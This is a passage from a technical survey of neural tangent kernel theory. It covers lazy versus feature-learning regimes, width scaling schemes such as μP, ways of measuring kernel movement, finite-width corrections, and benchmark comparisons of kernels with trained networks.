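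The general criterion compares the distance that the output has to travel with the curvature of the model. Let $h$ be the model before multiplication, $y^*$ the target, and $Dh$ and $D^2h$ the first and second derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights at the start of training. For squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\kappa=\frac1\alpha\,\|\alpha h(w_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}$$

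is much smaller than 1. In the example $\kappa=1/(2\alpha)$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move a distance of order $1/\alpha$, and the output differs from that of the linearized model by the same order. The proof applies to almost any smooth model with adjustable parameters, whether or not it is a neural network.

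Larger initial weights have a similar effect. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every initial weight multiplies the output by four, so it acts like a fourfold increase in $\alpha$, provided the initial output stays bounded.

In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate a network of three units on two-dimensional inputs. With $\alpha=30$, the loss dropped while the weights barely moved. With $\alpha=0.1$, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units that generated the labels. The architecture and width were the same in both runs.

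### Why the power of the width matters

The usual scaling divides the sum of $m$ units by $\sqrt m$, which is the same as multiplying their average by $\sqrt m$. This multiplier grows with width, reaching 100 at 10,000 units. Dividing by $m$ instead gives the average itself, so the multiplier is 1 at every width. For a two-layer network with a factor $a(m)$ in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected value of $\kappa$, up to a constant, by $1/\sqrt m+1/(m\,a(m))$. The bound goes to zero as the width grows if $a=1/\sqrt m$, but not if $a=1/m$. The 200-unit network above is an average times $\alpha$, so the usual scaling would correspond to $\alpha\approx14$.

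The $1/m$ version is known as mean-field scaling. Each hidden weight's gradient is of order $1/m$, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to $m$ for the weights to change appreciably in a fixed number of steps. With that learning rate, every unit moves an order-one distance. The limit is still tractable because, as Huang and Deng explain, one can follow the distribution of the units' weights instead of each unit. The kernel is an average over this distribution, so at infinite width it is deterministic, but it changes as the distribution does.

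If every layer of a deep network divides by the width and the weights are independent with mean zero, the pre-activations beyond the first layer shrink to zero as the width grows. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that such a network can still leave this trivial state and learn features in every layer after the first gradient step if the learning rates scale suitably with width.

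In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proposed a simpler remedy, the maximal update parameterization (μP). It keeps the usual scale in the middle layers, shrinks the initial output weights and gives each kind of layer its own learning rate. The table compares how these quantities scale with the width $m$. The learning rates are for the weights that actually multiply the activations. In all three schemes, the input weights start at order one and the middle weights at order $1/\sqrt m$.

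| Scheme | Initial output weights | Learning rate: input, middle, output | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at the largest stable rate | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$, $1/m$, $1/m$ | Fixed kernel |
| NTK scaling | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$, $1/m$, $1/m$ | Fixed kernel |
| μP | $1/m$ | $m$, $1$, $1/m$ | Changing features |

With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to mean-field scaling. It differs from NTK scaling in how much a single gradient step changes each hidden unit. The gradient that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to its output weight. Under NTK scaling, the step moves each unit by order $1/\sqrt m$, as in the first section. Under μP, the output weight is of order $1/m$, but the learning rate is of order $m$, so the activation changes by order one.

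Yang and Hu studied scalings in which every initial weight size and learning rate is a power of the width. They proved that if training is stable and changes the function at all, the infinite-width limit either changes the last hidden layer's features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes a tanh activation or a smoothed ReLU, and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. Some assumption about the activation is necessary, because a linear network that trains only its first layer does both.

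In every feature-learning limit of this family, the untrained network computes zero everywhere, so the random leftover term from the first section disappears. Very wide μP networks trained on the same data in the same order should therefore make nearly the same predictions, unlike networks in the kernel limit.

Whether a network is lazy depends on how it is scaled, not only on its width. Under standard and NTK scaling, networks become lazy as they widen if the dataset and the number of training steps stay fixed. Under μP, no width is enough to make a network lazy, while even a narrow network can be lazy if its output multiplier is large. Yang and Hu also stress that the theorem does not rule out feature learning in a finite network with standard scaling. One therefore has to measure a particular network to find out which regime it is in.

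### Measuring how far the kernel moves

The measurements require the initial weights and several later checkpoints, including some from the first pass through the data. The empirical NTK is computed at every checkpoint on the same set of inputs, some from the training set and some held out. Random elements such as dropout need to be off during these computations, because they would change the kernel between measurements even if the weights stayed the same.

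The simplest measure is the relative change

$$R_t=\frac{\|\hat\Theta_t-\hat\Theta_0\|}{\|\hat\Theta_0\|},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value near zero throughout training supports the kernel description, especially if it falls further as the width increases. A value near one or above means that the kernel at the end isn't the one at the start.

A network can learn the same function as its linearization even when $R_t$ is large. If the whole kernel grows by a common factor, gradient descent with very small steps follows the same path at a different speed and ends at the same function. In the one-unit network with $\alpha=1$, the kernel doubles, but the network still learns $f(x)=x$ for positive inputs, as its linearization does.

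$R_t$ can also be small when the kernel has changed in an important way, because the largest eigenvalues dominate the norm. Suppose training multiplied the eigenvalue of the two-layer ReLU kernel on the circle at frequency 10 by ten and changed nothing else. The learning time at that frequency would drop from 1,410 to 141, but $R_t$ would be only 0.03.

To ignore changes in overall size, researchers measure the alignment between the two kernel matrices, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each is treated as a long vector. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, subtract it from one to get a kernel distance:

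$$S=1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Theta_0\hat\Theta_t)}{\|\hat\Theta_0\|\,\|\hat\Theta_t\|}.$$

A distance that stays near zero supports the kernel description, and a large one counts against it. But kernels with very different biases can also be close by this measure. The two kernels on the circle compared earlier, one for training all layers and one for training only the last, have an alignment of 0.98 and a distance of 0.017, yet their learning times at frequency 10 differ by a factor of 51. Nearly all of the alignment comes from the constant and frequency 1, where both kernels put most of their weight.

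A small distance between $\hat\Theta_0$ and $\hat\Theta_t$ is therefore good evidence that the kernels agree on the leading eigenfunctions, but poor evidence that they agree on fine detail. To test a particular function, a researcher should compute how quickly each kernel learns it, or compare the predictions of kernel regression with the two kernels. The alignment between a kernel and the labels doesn't test this, because it can be high or low whether or not the network still follows its initial kernel.

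Measuring the movement of weights or activations instead of the kernel takes less compute, but the result depends on how one normalizes the movement. An absolute norm over a whole layer, such as the one St-Arnaud and colleagues used, can suggest feature learning in a network whose kernel is freezing. For ReLU networks, Chizat and colleagues measured the share of units that are active on the same inputs before and after training. A share close to 100% strongly suggests that the network is behaving like its linearization.

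### Training the linearized network alongside

A more direct test is to train the linearized network itself, from the same initial weights, with the same examples in the same order and the same learning rate. At each checkpoint, compare the two functions on held-out inputs:

$$G_t=\frac{\|f_t-f^{\text{lin}}_t\|}{\|f^{\text{lin}}_t-f_0\|}.$$

$G_t$ is the gap between the trained network and its linearization, divided by how far the linearized network has moved from the initial function. If $G_t$ stays small, the kernel at initialization accounts for the trained function, however much the weights have changed. If $G_t$ approaches one, the two networks differ by about as much as training changed the linearized one.

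The comparison has to use individual predictions on new inputs, because any two networks that fit the training labels agree on the training set. Equal test accuracy is also weak evidence, since two classifiers can make the same number of errors on different images.

Disagreement between a network and its linearized version also needs careful interpretation, because the linearized network may have failed to train. When Chizat and colleagues linearized widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a linearized VGG-11 reached only 61% accuracy on its training images, against 99.9% for the ordinary version. They attributed this to poor conditioning, a very large spread between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues. In such cases, a gap in test accuracy reflects both the kernel's bias and incomplete training. If the dataset is small enough, solving the kernel regression directly separates the two.

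A linearized network trained on squared loss diverges if the learning rate exceeds a limit set by its largest kernel eigenvalue, while the real network may move to a region where the same rate is stable. Lowering the rate for both makes the comparison possible but also makes the real network lazier than it was in the original run.

Comparing a trained network with the infinite-width kernel tests a stronger claim than comparing it with the linearized network, because a finite network's kernel already differs from the infinite-width kernel before training.

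### Varying the width and the output scale

The remaining test is to train the network at several widths, say 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, with the data and scaling scheme fixed. If the network is approaching a kernel limit, both $R_t$ and $G_t$ should shrink steadily as width increases. If they level off above zero, the network is approaching a limit in which features change during training.

The loss alone can't distinguish a kernel limit from a feature-learning limit, because both produce loss curves that stop depending on width. Vyas and colleagues, in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), compared feature-learning networks of different widths on vision and language tasks. Sufficiently wide networks learned similar functions and internal representations, and large learning rates affected them similarly. Agreement across widths therefore shows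 that some infinite-width limit describes the network well, but doesn't show which one.

Changing the output scale at a fixed width helps to test whether a trained network is lazy, meaning that it still follows its initial kernel. The experimenter subtracts the network's initial output, multiplies the difference by $\alpha$, divides the loss by $\alpha^2$, and retrains with several values of $\alpha$. If the original network was already lazy, increasing $\alpha$ should hardly change its learning curve or predictions. If the results change and then reach a plateau, the plateau is the lazy regime and the original network was outside it.

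Chizat and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 million in a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off. On the plateau, the ReLU activations were highly stable, suggesting that the network behaved like its linearization. Training accuracy was also low at large $\alpha$, so the size of the fall doesn't cleanly measure what feature learning contributes. Their synthetic experiment, which has fewer complications, used 100-dimensional inputs and labels from a network of three units. Networks with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling generalized poorly as the width increased, while the test loss under the $1/m$ scaling stayed close to zero.

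A sweep over the output scale $\alpha$ can mislead if the experimenter doesn't subtract the initial function, because multiplying by $\alpha$ then also multiplies the random part of the predictions. It can also mislead if the learning rate suits only one value of $\alpha$, so Chizat and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates.

No published threshold for $R_t$, $S$ or $G_t$ separates lazy from rich training in general. According to Huang and Deng, even whether there is a sharp transition between the regimes depends on the model. A reasonable conclusion includes the quantity measured, the inputs and the training time, for example that a network's predictions on held-out data stayed within 5% of its linearization's predictions for the first ten epochs (passes through the training data).

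### Corrections at finite width

Networks with standard scaling and moderate width often lie between the extremes, with a kernel that moves a little. Researchers have calculated corrections for these networks in powers of $1/m$. One correction accounts for the randomness of the initial kernel, whose variance is of order $1/m$ at fixed depth, and another accounts for the kernel's movement during training.

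Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived equations for the movement. Write $K^{(2)}$ for the empirical NTK. Its rate of change depends on a function $K^{(3)}$ of three inputs, which measures how the kernel between two of them responds to a gradient step on the third:

$$\frac{d}{dt}K^{(2)}(x,x')=-\frac1n\sum_{j}K^{(3)}(x,x',x_j)\,\bigl(f(x_j)-y_j\bigr).$$

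The change in $K^{(3)}$ depends in the same way on a function $K^{(4)}$ of four inputs, and so on without end. Because the training errors appear in every equation, the kernel adapts to the labels, unlike the infinite-width NTK.

The sizes of these functions explain why the kernel moves so little. In a two-layer network, each unit contributes a term of order $m^{-3/2}$ to $K^{(3)}$. Reversing the signs of all the output weights reverses the sign of $K^{(3)}$ and leaves $K^{(2)}$ unchanged, so with random output weights the terms largely cancel. Their sum is of order $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt m$ if all $m$ terms had the same sign. $K^{(4)}$ is also of order $1/m$, so $K^{(3)}$ grows by at most that order per unit of time. Huang and Yau conclude that, apart from logarithmic factors, the kernel changes at a rate of at most order $(1+t)/m$. This proves, for smooth activations, the $1/m$ behaviour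 that Lee and colleagues had seen in experiments.

Holding a high-order function fixed closes the system. If $K^{(4)}$ is fixed, only the outputs, $K^{(2)}$ and $K^{(3)}$ evolve, and the approximation error at a fixed time falls as $1/m^2$. Storing $K^{(4)}$ takes a lot of memory because it has an entry for every set of four inputs, or 268 million entries for 128 examples and a trillion for 1,000.

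The guarantee also holds only up to a time of order $\sqrt{\lambda m/n}$ at best, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. Fitting the data takes a time of order $n/\lambda$, so the guarantee covers all of training only if the width is at least of order $(n/\lambda)^3$. For 1,000 examples and $\lambda=1$, that is a billion units, ignoring constants. The equations are therefore more useful for explaining how a kernel starts to change than for predicting its final form. They also don't lead to μP, because all their corrections vanish as the width goes to infinity.

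The initial kernel varies more between random draws as depth grows relative to width. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated its mean and variance for a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers of width $m$. Up to constant factors,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)]^2}\sim e^{5L/m}.$$

The exponential is about 1.05 for ten layers of width 1,000, and 148 when depth equals width. When layers differ in width, the sum of $1/m_j$ over the layers replaces $L/m$. A bottleneck layer of ten units contributes as much to this sum as a hundred layers of 1,000 units.

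Depth also makes the kernel move faster. After one gradient step on a single input of dimension $d$, the average relative change in $\hat\Theta(x,x)$ is proportional to the learning rate and to

$$\frac{L^2}{md}\,e^{5L/m}.$$

At width 1,000, going from 10 to 100 layers multiplies this expression by about 157. Hanin and Nica suggest that a large ratio of depth to width makes training unstable, and conjecture that networks with a small but nonzero ratio may learn some features and remain trainable. The calculation covers only one step from initialization, and only fully connected ReLU networks.

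Their formula for the average of $\hat\Theta_0(x,x)$ doesn't contain the width, so for ReLU, finite width only scatters these diagonal entries around their infinite-width value. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) proved in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* that the diagonal needs no correction for any scale-invariant activation. They also computed the first-order corrections for arbitrary pairs of inputs, using diagrams from particle physics to organize the terms. The results matched the statistics of randomly sampled networks down to widths of about 20. So for shallow networks, the leading correction to the kernel's statistics can be accurate at widths far below those required by the theorems about training.

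### When the kernel moves during training

Fort and colleagues measured how the kernel changed during ordinary training, mainly in ResNet20, a 20-layer residual convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They repeated the measurements on other residual networks and a simple convolutional network. They computed both the distance from the kernel at the start of training and a kernel velocity, which is the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart divided by that interval.

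To find out when the kernel becomes useful, researchers trained the full network up to a chosen time, linearized it there, and continued training the linearized version. That version's final performance shows how good the kernel had become by that time. They also copied the network at various points in training and trained the copies on the same data in different orders. If the loss stays low along the straight line between the weights of two trained copies, both have ended in the same basin of the loss landscape.

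The kernel changed fastest at the start of training. The first two or three epochs determined which loss basin the network would end in. Within three or four epochs, the learned kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. After that, the kernel kept changing at a constant rate. A network linearized after 15% to 45% of the training time performed as well as one trained in full.

The kernel kept moving, but after a certain point its movement no longer affected final performance. For much of training, kernel learning could replace the ordinary network without loss of performance, but the kernel it used depended on the data and could not be calculated from the architecture alone. The velocity is also a poor measure of late changes in weaker components, because the large eigenvalues dominate the kernel distance.

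These measurements don't necessarily contradict Bowman and Montúfar's theorem that a network follows its initial kernel early in training. The theorem applies to training with infinitesimal steps and requires a width that grows as the fourth power of the training time. One epoch on CIFAR-10 usually consists of hundreds of large steps, which may take a 20-layer network beyond the time that the theorem covers at its width.

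Later work supports the finding that ordinary training changes the kernel. Huang and Deng review evidence that under full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, rises until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For squared loss, the sharpness of a linearized network is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix and so stays constant. A steady rise in sharpness therefore rules out a fixed kernel, and measuring sharpness takes much less computation than measuring the kernel. With small random batches, training usually stabilizes at lower sharpness, so a network whose sharpness never reaches $2/\eta$ isn't necessarily lazy.

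In 2020, many researchers assumed that infinitely wide networks had a fixed kernel, and explained feature learning as an effect of finite width. The 2023 comparison across widths made that explanation unlikely for networks with feature-learning scaling, because their behaviour hardly changed as width increased. According to Simon and colleagues, it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

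Vyas and colleagues found systematic effects of finite width late in training and after many repetitions of the data, and they traced these effects to the bias and variance of the network over random initializations. Their conclusion applies only to a fixed training time, so it leaves open what happens when width and training time grow together, as they do when developers scale up models.

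## Comparing kernel and network accuracy on real data

The tests in the previous section compare a network's predictions with its kernel's on each input. Most published comparisons measure only each one's accuracy on a benchmark. Equal accuracy is only weak evidence that a network follows its kernel. A large gap shows that the two learned different functions, but it reflects the kernel's bias only if nothing else differed between them.

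### What a fair comparison holds equal

For a fair comparison, the kernel must come from the network's own architecture, and both must be trained on the same examples. Preprocessing can matter just as much. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that mild whitening, which makes an image's pixels less correlated, raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a pooled convolutional NTK from 77.0% to 83.2%, and that of the matching network from 80.3% to 84.9%. The network is more accurate with or without whitening if both get the same preprocessing, but whitening only the kernel's images would put the kernel three points ahead.

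Data augmentation is harder to equalize between kernels and networks. A network can train on fresh random variants of each image in every epoch, but each variant added to a kernel's training set enlarges the kernel matrix.

Comparisons usually train the network on squared loss, because kernel regression minimizes it. This can understate the accuracy the network can reach. Switching to cross-entropy raised the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' basic fully connected network from 47.8% to 55.0%. Regularization also doesn't match exactly, because a ridge penalty on the NTK penalizes the weights' distance from their initial values, while weight decay, the usual penalty for networks, penalizes their distance from zero.

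The right settings depend on the purpose of the comparison. To test whether a network behaves like its kernel, the experimenter should use a small learning rate and no weight decay, because large learning rates and weight decay both break the correspondence. To find out which method predicts better, both should be tuned with similar effort on validation data.

The kernel regression also has to be solved accurately. For pooled convolutional kernels, rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic exceed the smallest eigenvalues at about 10,000 images, so the calculation needs 64 bits. Training a linearized network instead can understate the kernel's accuracy. After more than 10 million steps, the best linearized pooled network of Lee and colleagues had fitted less than 90% of its training images. Its test accuracy was about 70%, compared with 77% for exact kernel regression.

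### The first exact convolutional kernels

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient algorithm for computing a convolutional network's NTK exactly, and applied it to all of CIFAR-10. They compared each kernel with a network of the same design and 1,024 channels per layer. Both methods used squared loss, without augmentation, weight decay, dropout or batch normalization (a rescaling of activations during training). In the table, "flattened" networks are those without pooling.

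| Depth | Flattened network | Its NTK | Pooled network | Its NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

With pooling, the best network was about six percentage points more accurate than the best kernel. Without pooling, the kernel was more accurate up to depth 6, but the network led by 11.5 points at depth 21. The kernel's lead at depth 3 is partly due to poor optimization, because the network without pooling never fit all its training images at that depth.

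Some design choices favoured the networks. Arora and colleagues reported each network's result at the best of three learning rates but used no ridge penalty for the kernels. They also multiplied the networks' output by 0.05 to keep the initial function small, which moved the networks away from the lazy regime.

### Changing one training choice at a time

Lee and colleagues investigated which training choices make networks differ from their kernels. They used a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. In the basic version, they trained the networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and a small constant learning rate until the networks fitted the data. They chose the kernels' ridge penalties and the networks' settings using 5,000 validation images. The table gives test accuracies for networks with NTK scaling,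 without whitening or augmentation.

| Method | Fully connected | Flattened convolutional | Pooled convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| Large learning rate, early stopping | 49.2% | 61.6% | 82.4% |
| Weight decay, early stopping | 54.3% | 75.9% | 81.2% |
| All three | 55.4% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Average of 64 basic networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| NTK | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
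| NNGP kernel | 58.6% | 66.7% | 78.0% |

The fully connected kernels are more accurate than any individual network in the first column, but averaging the outputs of 64 networks closes the gap. A single network's predictions retain part of its random initial function, and subtracting that function raised the basic network's accuracy from 46.2% to 51.7%. Lee and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks trail their kernels mainly because of this random variation from initialization.

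Averaging has the opposite effect for pooled networks, widening their lead over the NTK from 3.6 points to 8.2. Random variation therefore makes the difference between a pooled network and its kernel look smaller than it is.

For flattened convolutional networks, whether the kernel or the network is more accurate depends on how the network is trained. The kernel was six percentage points more accurate than the basic network, but nine points less accurate than the network trained with weight decay and early stopping. With weight decay but no early stopping, the network reached only 61.3%. A large learning rate barely improved the network's accuracy under NTK scaling, but raised it by about five points under standard scaling.

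The NNGP kernel usually matched or beat the NTK when each had a well-chosen ridge penalty, and the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. The NTK, which describes a fully trained wide network, is therefore not necessarily the more accurate kernel.

### The strongest image kernels

Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, tried to build the most accurate kernel they could by combining simple operations that mirror a network's layers. On CIFAR-10, these compositional kernels were much more accurate than NTKs. The best network reached 96% accuracy and its compositional kernel reached 90%, the highest of any kernel method at the time.

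That six-point gap comes from an uneven comparison. Lee and colleagues point out that the best kernel has no exactly corresponding finite network, and that its designers tuned it on the test set, which inflates its accuracy. But the network was trained with fuller data augmentation, while the kernel used only mirror images.

In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the calculation over many machines, which made the augmentation more equal between kernel and network. Their largest kernel matrix covered five million images and took up about 100 terabytes. Using 20 versions of each CIFAR-10 training image, a tuned kernel of the same family reached 91.2%, a new record for a pure kernel method but 4.8 points below the 96% network. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for the same classes, the kernel reached 79.4%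 and the network 89.8%, a gap of 10.4 points.

The kernel's lead over fully connected networks also disappeared with augmentation. The kernel reached 64.1% with 20 versions of each image, while the network reached 65.3% with basic training and 69.4% with a large learning rate and weight decay. The two methods used different kinds of augmentation, so the exact margin means little.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, a pooled kernel reached 44.7% accuracy without augmentation. Two modern networks had published accuracies of 43.1% and 45.4%, also without augmentation. The kernel was competitive, but neither network shared its architecture, so these results don't compare a network with its own kernel.

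Computation remains a serious obstacle. Even on the original CIFAR-10, this kind of kernel takes around 300 GPU-hours to compute, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel, but it cuts the error from about 40% to about 10%.

### How error falls with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can miss the most important difference, which is how fast error falls as the dataset grows. Over a wide range of sizes, the error of both kernels and networks often falls roughly as a power of the number of examples, $E(n)\approx An^{-\beta}$. Adlam and colleagues observed such curves over four to five orders of magnitude for all three kernels they tested on synthetic CIFAR-style images. The more elaborate kernels had larger exponents. Since kernel error can also follow a power law, a power law alone is not evidence that a network learns features, and the exponents have to be compared.

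Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured these exponents for a convolutional network and its kernels. They used NTK scaling, squared loss and the same optimizer and stopping rule so that all three models would agree at infinite width. On synthetic images of dogs and horses, the exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the empirical NTK at initialization. For classifying house numbers as odd or even, the exponents were 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19, in the same order.

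To see what such a difference means, suppose that a network and its infinite-width kernel both have 12% error with 1,000 examples and then follow the first pair of exponents exactly:

$$E_{\text{net}}=0.12\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^{-0.307},\qquad E_{\text{ker}}=0.12\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^{-0.213}.$$

| Examples | Network error | Kernel error | Examples the kernel needs to match the network |
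|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 36 |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 28,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 760,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 21 million |

A benchmark with 100 examples would favour the kernel, one with 1,000 would show a tie, and one with 10,000 would show a seemingly minor 1.4-point lead for the network. The lead is still 1.4 points at a million examples, but the kernel then needs 21 times as much data to match the network. The amount of data the kernel needs to match a network trained on $n$ examples grows as $n^{0.307/0.213}\approx n^{1.44}$.

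A difference in the constant $A$ matters much less than a difference in the exponent. If both exponents were 0.307 and the kernel's error were always 20% higher than the network's, the kernel would need 1.8 times as many examples at every size.

Crossings like the one in the table can happen in practice. In classifying dogs and horses, the network did not beat the infinite-width kernel on the smallest datasets, but in classifying house numbers, it was ahead even on those. Vyas and colleagues add that changing hyperparameters can change which is more accurate at a given dataset size, and that exponents are less sensitive to such choices.

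The network's advantage held across a range of settings. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024. It was 0.294 with full-batch gradient descent and 0.292 without early stopping. The learning rate mattered more. Tripling it raised the exponent to 0.333, dividing it by 10 lowered the exponent to 0.262, and dividing it by 1,000 lowered it to 0.204, slightly below the infinite-width kernel's. That last experiment took too much compute to repeat at other widths, so it is unclear whether the advantage would disappear altogether with infinitesimal steps, though it did not on a small synthetic task.

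The exact value of 0.307 also depends on the fitted formula, $A(1/n+\alpha)^\beta$, in which the error levels off at a floor set by $\alpha$. The network's measured error was 15.0% with 500 examples, 8.1% with 4,000, 6.6% with 8,000 and 4.1% with 64,000. The error therefore falls with an exponent of about 0.30 between 500 and 4,000 examples, and about 0.23 between 8,000 and 64,000. In the fitted formula, the floor accounts for this flattening. The pure power laws in the table have no floor, so they illustrate the effect of an exponent but don't forecast the error on this task.

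Under NTK scaling, with the number of examples fixed at 4,000, the network's error on this task first fell as its width grew, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The empirical NTK's error fell steadily towards the same limit from above. Theories of overparameterized networks need to explain why the network did best at an intermediate width.

### Tabular, protein and molecular data

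Networks outperform kernels mainly on images. Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, reported that the NTK did well on small tabular datasets. Lee and colleagues compared only the NNGP kernel and the NTK on standard tabular regression tasks. The NNGP kernel often had lower error, though less consistently than on images.

Adlam and colleagues tested kernels on larger scientific datasets. In one task, the model predicts how well variants of a virus's shell protein function, and the score is the rank correlation with laboratory measurements. The dataset has six training and test splits, which test different kinds of extrapolation. A convolutional kernel beat the best previously reported method on three splits, by as much as 0.64 to 0.48, and lost narrowly on the other three, for instance by 0.71 to 0.74.

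In the other task, the model predicts the biological activity of molecules from their graphs of atoms and bonds. With 350,000 training molecules, a graph kernel had an average precision of 0.265. Two simple graph networks had scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best specialized network had scored 0.301.

Both results show that kernels can be useful where researchers don't have a highly developed architecture. They are weaker evidence about how networks compare with their own kernels, because the competing scores came from other studies. Adlam and colleagues also chose the kernels from 1,000 hyperparameter trials, which included the choice between the NNGP kernel and the NTK, and the earlier studies may have searched less.

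### The position by data type

The following table uses figures from 2019 to 2023. In 2025, Tian and colleagues still described a noticeable gap between NTK regression and deep networks.

| Data and architecture | Result | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Small tabular datasets | The NTK does well | Says little about large tables |
| Images, fully connected | The kernel beats single networks and matches their average | Networks lead with augmentation |
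| Images, convolution without pooling | The kernel beats a basic network but loses to a well-tuned one | Depends on depth, weight decay and early stopping |
| Images, convolution with pooling | Networks usually lead, often by about five points | The kernel led at depth 3 |
| Protein variants | The kernel wins on three of six divisions of the data | No matched networks |
| Molecules | The kernel beats simple graph networks but not the best | No matched tuning |

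A kernel can help rank tasks and architectures even when it is less accurate than the network. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found that the alignment between a task and the empirical NTK at initialization was a good guide to which tasks would be harder for a deep network. Shankar and colleagues found that an architecture's accuracy strongly predicted its kernel's accuracy. Arora and colleagues proposed choosing architectures by testing their kernels on 2,000 images, a method that correctly favoured pooling. But it would have missed the benefit of depth in flattened networks, whose accuracy rose by 15.6 points between depths 3 and 21 while the full kernel's accuracy fell slightly.

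The benchmark results don't identify the cause of the accuracy gap. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) attributes it to the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide network, which prevents the network from learning representations from the data. The effects of width and learning rate are consistent with this explanation, but these experiments varied training choices without isolating what the networks had learned. Isolating this requires targets whose structure the experimenter knows in advance.

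## Targets that trained networks learn from fewer examples

The gap between networks and kernels is much easier to explain when the experimenter chooses the target. Many targets depend on only a few directions or coordinates of the input. A fixed kernel can't concentrate on them because it doesn't depend on the labels. Gradient descent outside the lazy regime can find these directions, and the network then needs only enough examples to learn a function of a few variables. However, the proofs of this advantage assume particular data and targets, and on some realistic tasks a fixed kernel does as well or better.

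### A single neuron

Suppose the target is a single neuron, $f^*(x)=\sigma(w_*\cdot x)$, and the inputs are spread evenly over all directions in $d$ dimensions. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier results for this case. A gradient-trained network with one hidden neuron learns the target from about $d\log d$ examples, which is about 460 for $d=100$, ignoring constants. The corresponding kernel's error stays above a positive constant as $d$ grows, even if the number of examples grows as any fixed power of $d$.

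A rotation-invariant kernel needs many examples to learn the target because it spreads its learnability budget evenly over all functions of the same degree, while the target contains only one function of each degree. For a ReLU neuron in high dimension, the constant makes up 32% of the target's mean square, the linear part 50%, the quadratic part 16%, and the even degrees from 4 upwards the remaining 2%. In 100 dimensions there are about 4.4 million independent functions of degree 4, so recovering half of the degree-4 part takes at least 2.2 million examples, and degree 6 takes far more.

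When the target is a ReLU neuron, the kernel's need for more examples matters only if the prediction has to be very accurate. A good kernel can learn all but the last 2% of the target from tens of thousands of examples. It needs many more for targets with more of their variance in high degrees. The network in this comparison has an advantage because it has the same form as the target and only has to find one vector of 100 numbers. A wide network with random initial weights has to find the direction of that vector in another way.

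### How one gradient step finds the direction

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian, the network's initial output is zero, and the target has mean zero. The expected gradient for a ReLU unit with unit-length weights $w$ is then proportional to

$$\mathbb E\bigl[f^*(x)\,x\,\mathbf 1_{w\cdot x\ge0}\bigr]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[f^*(x)\,x]+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,Hw,$$

where $H$ is the target's average Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives averaged over the inputs. The first term is the direction of the target's linear part and is the same for every unit. The second differs between units, but $Hw$ always lies in the space of relevant directions, because the target's second derivatives vanish along all the others.

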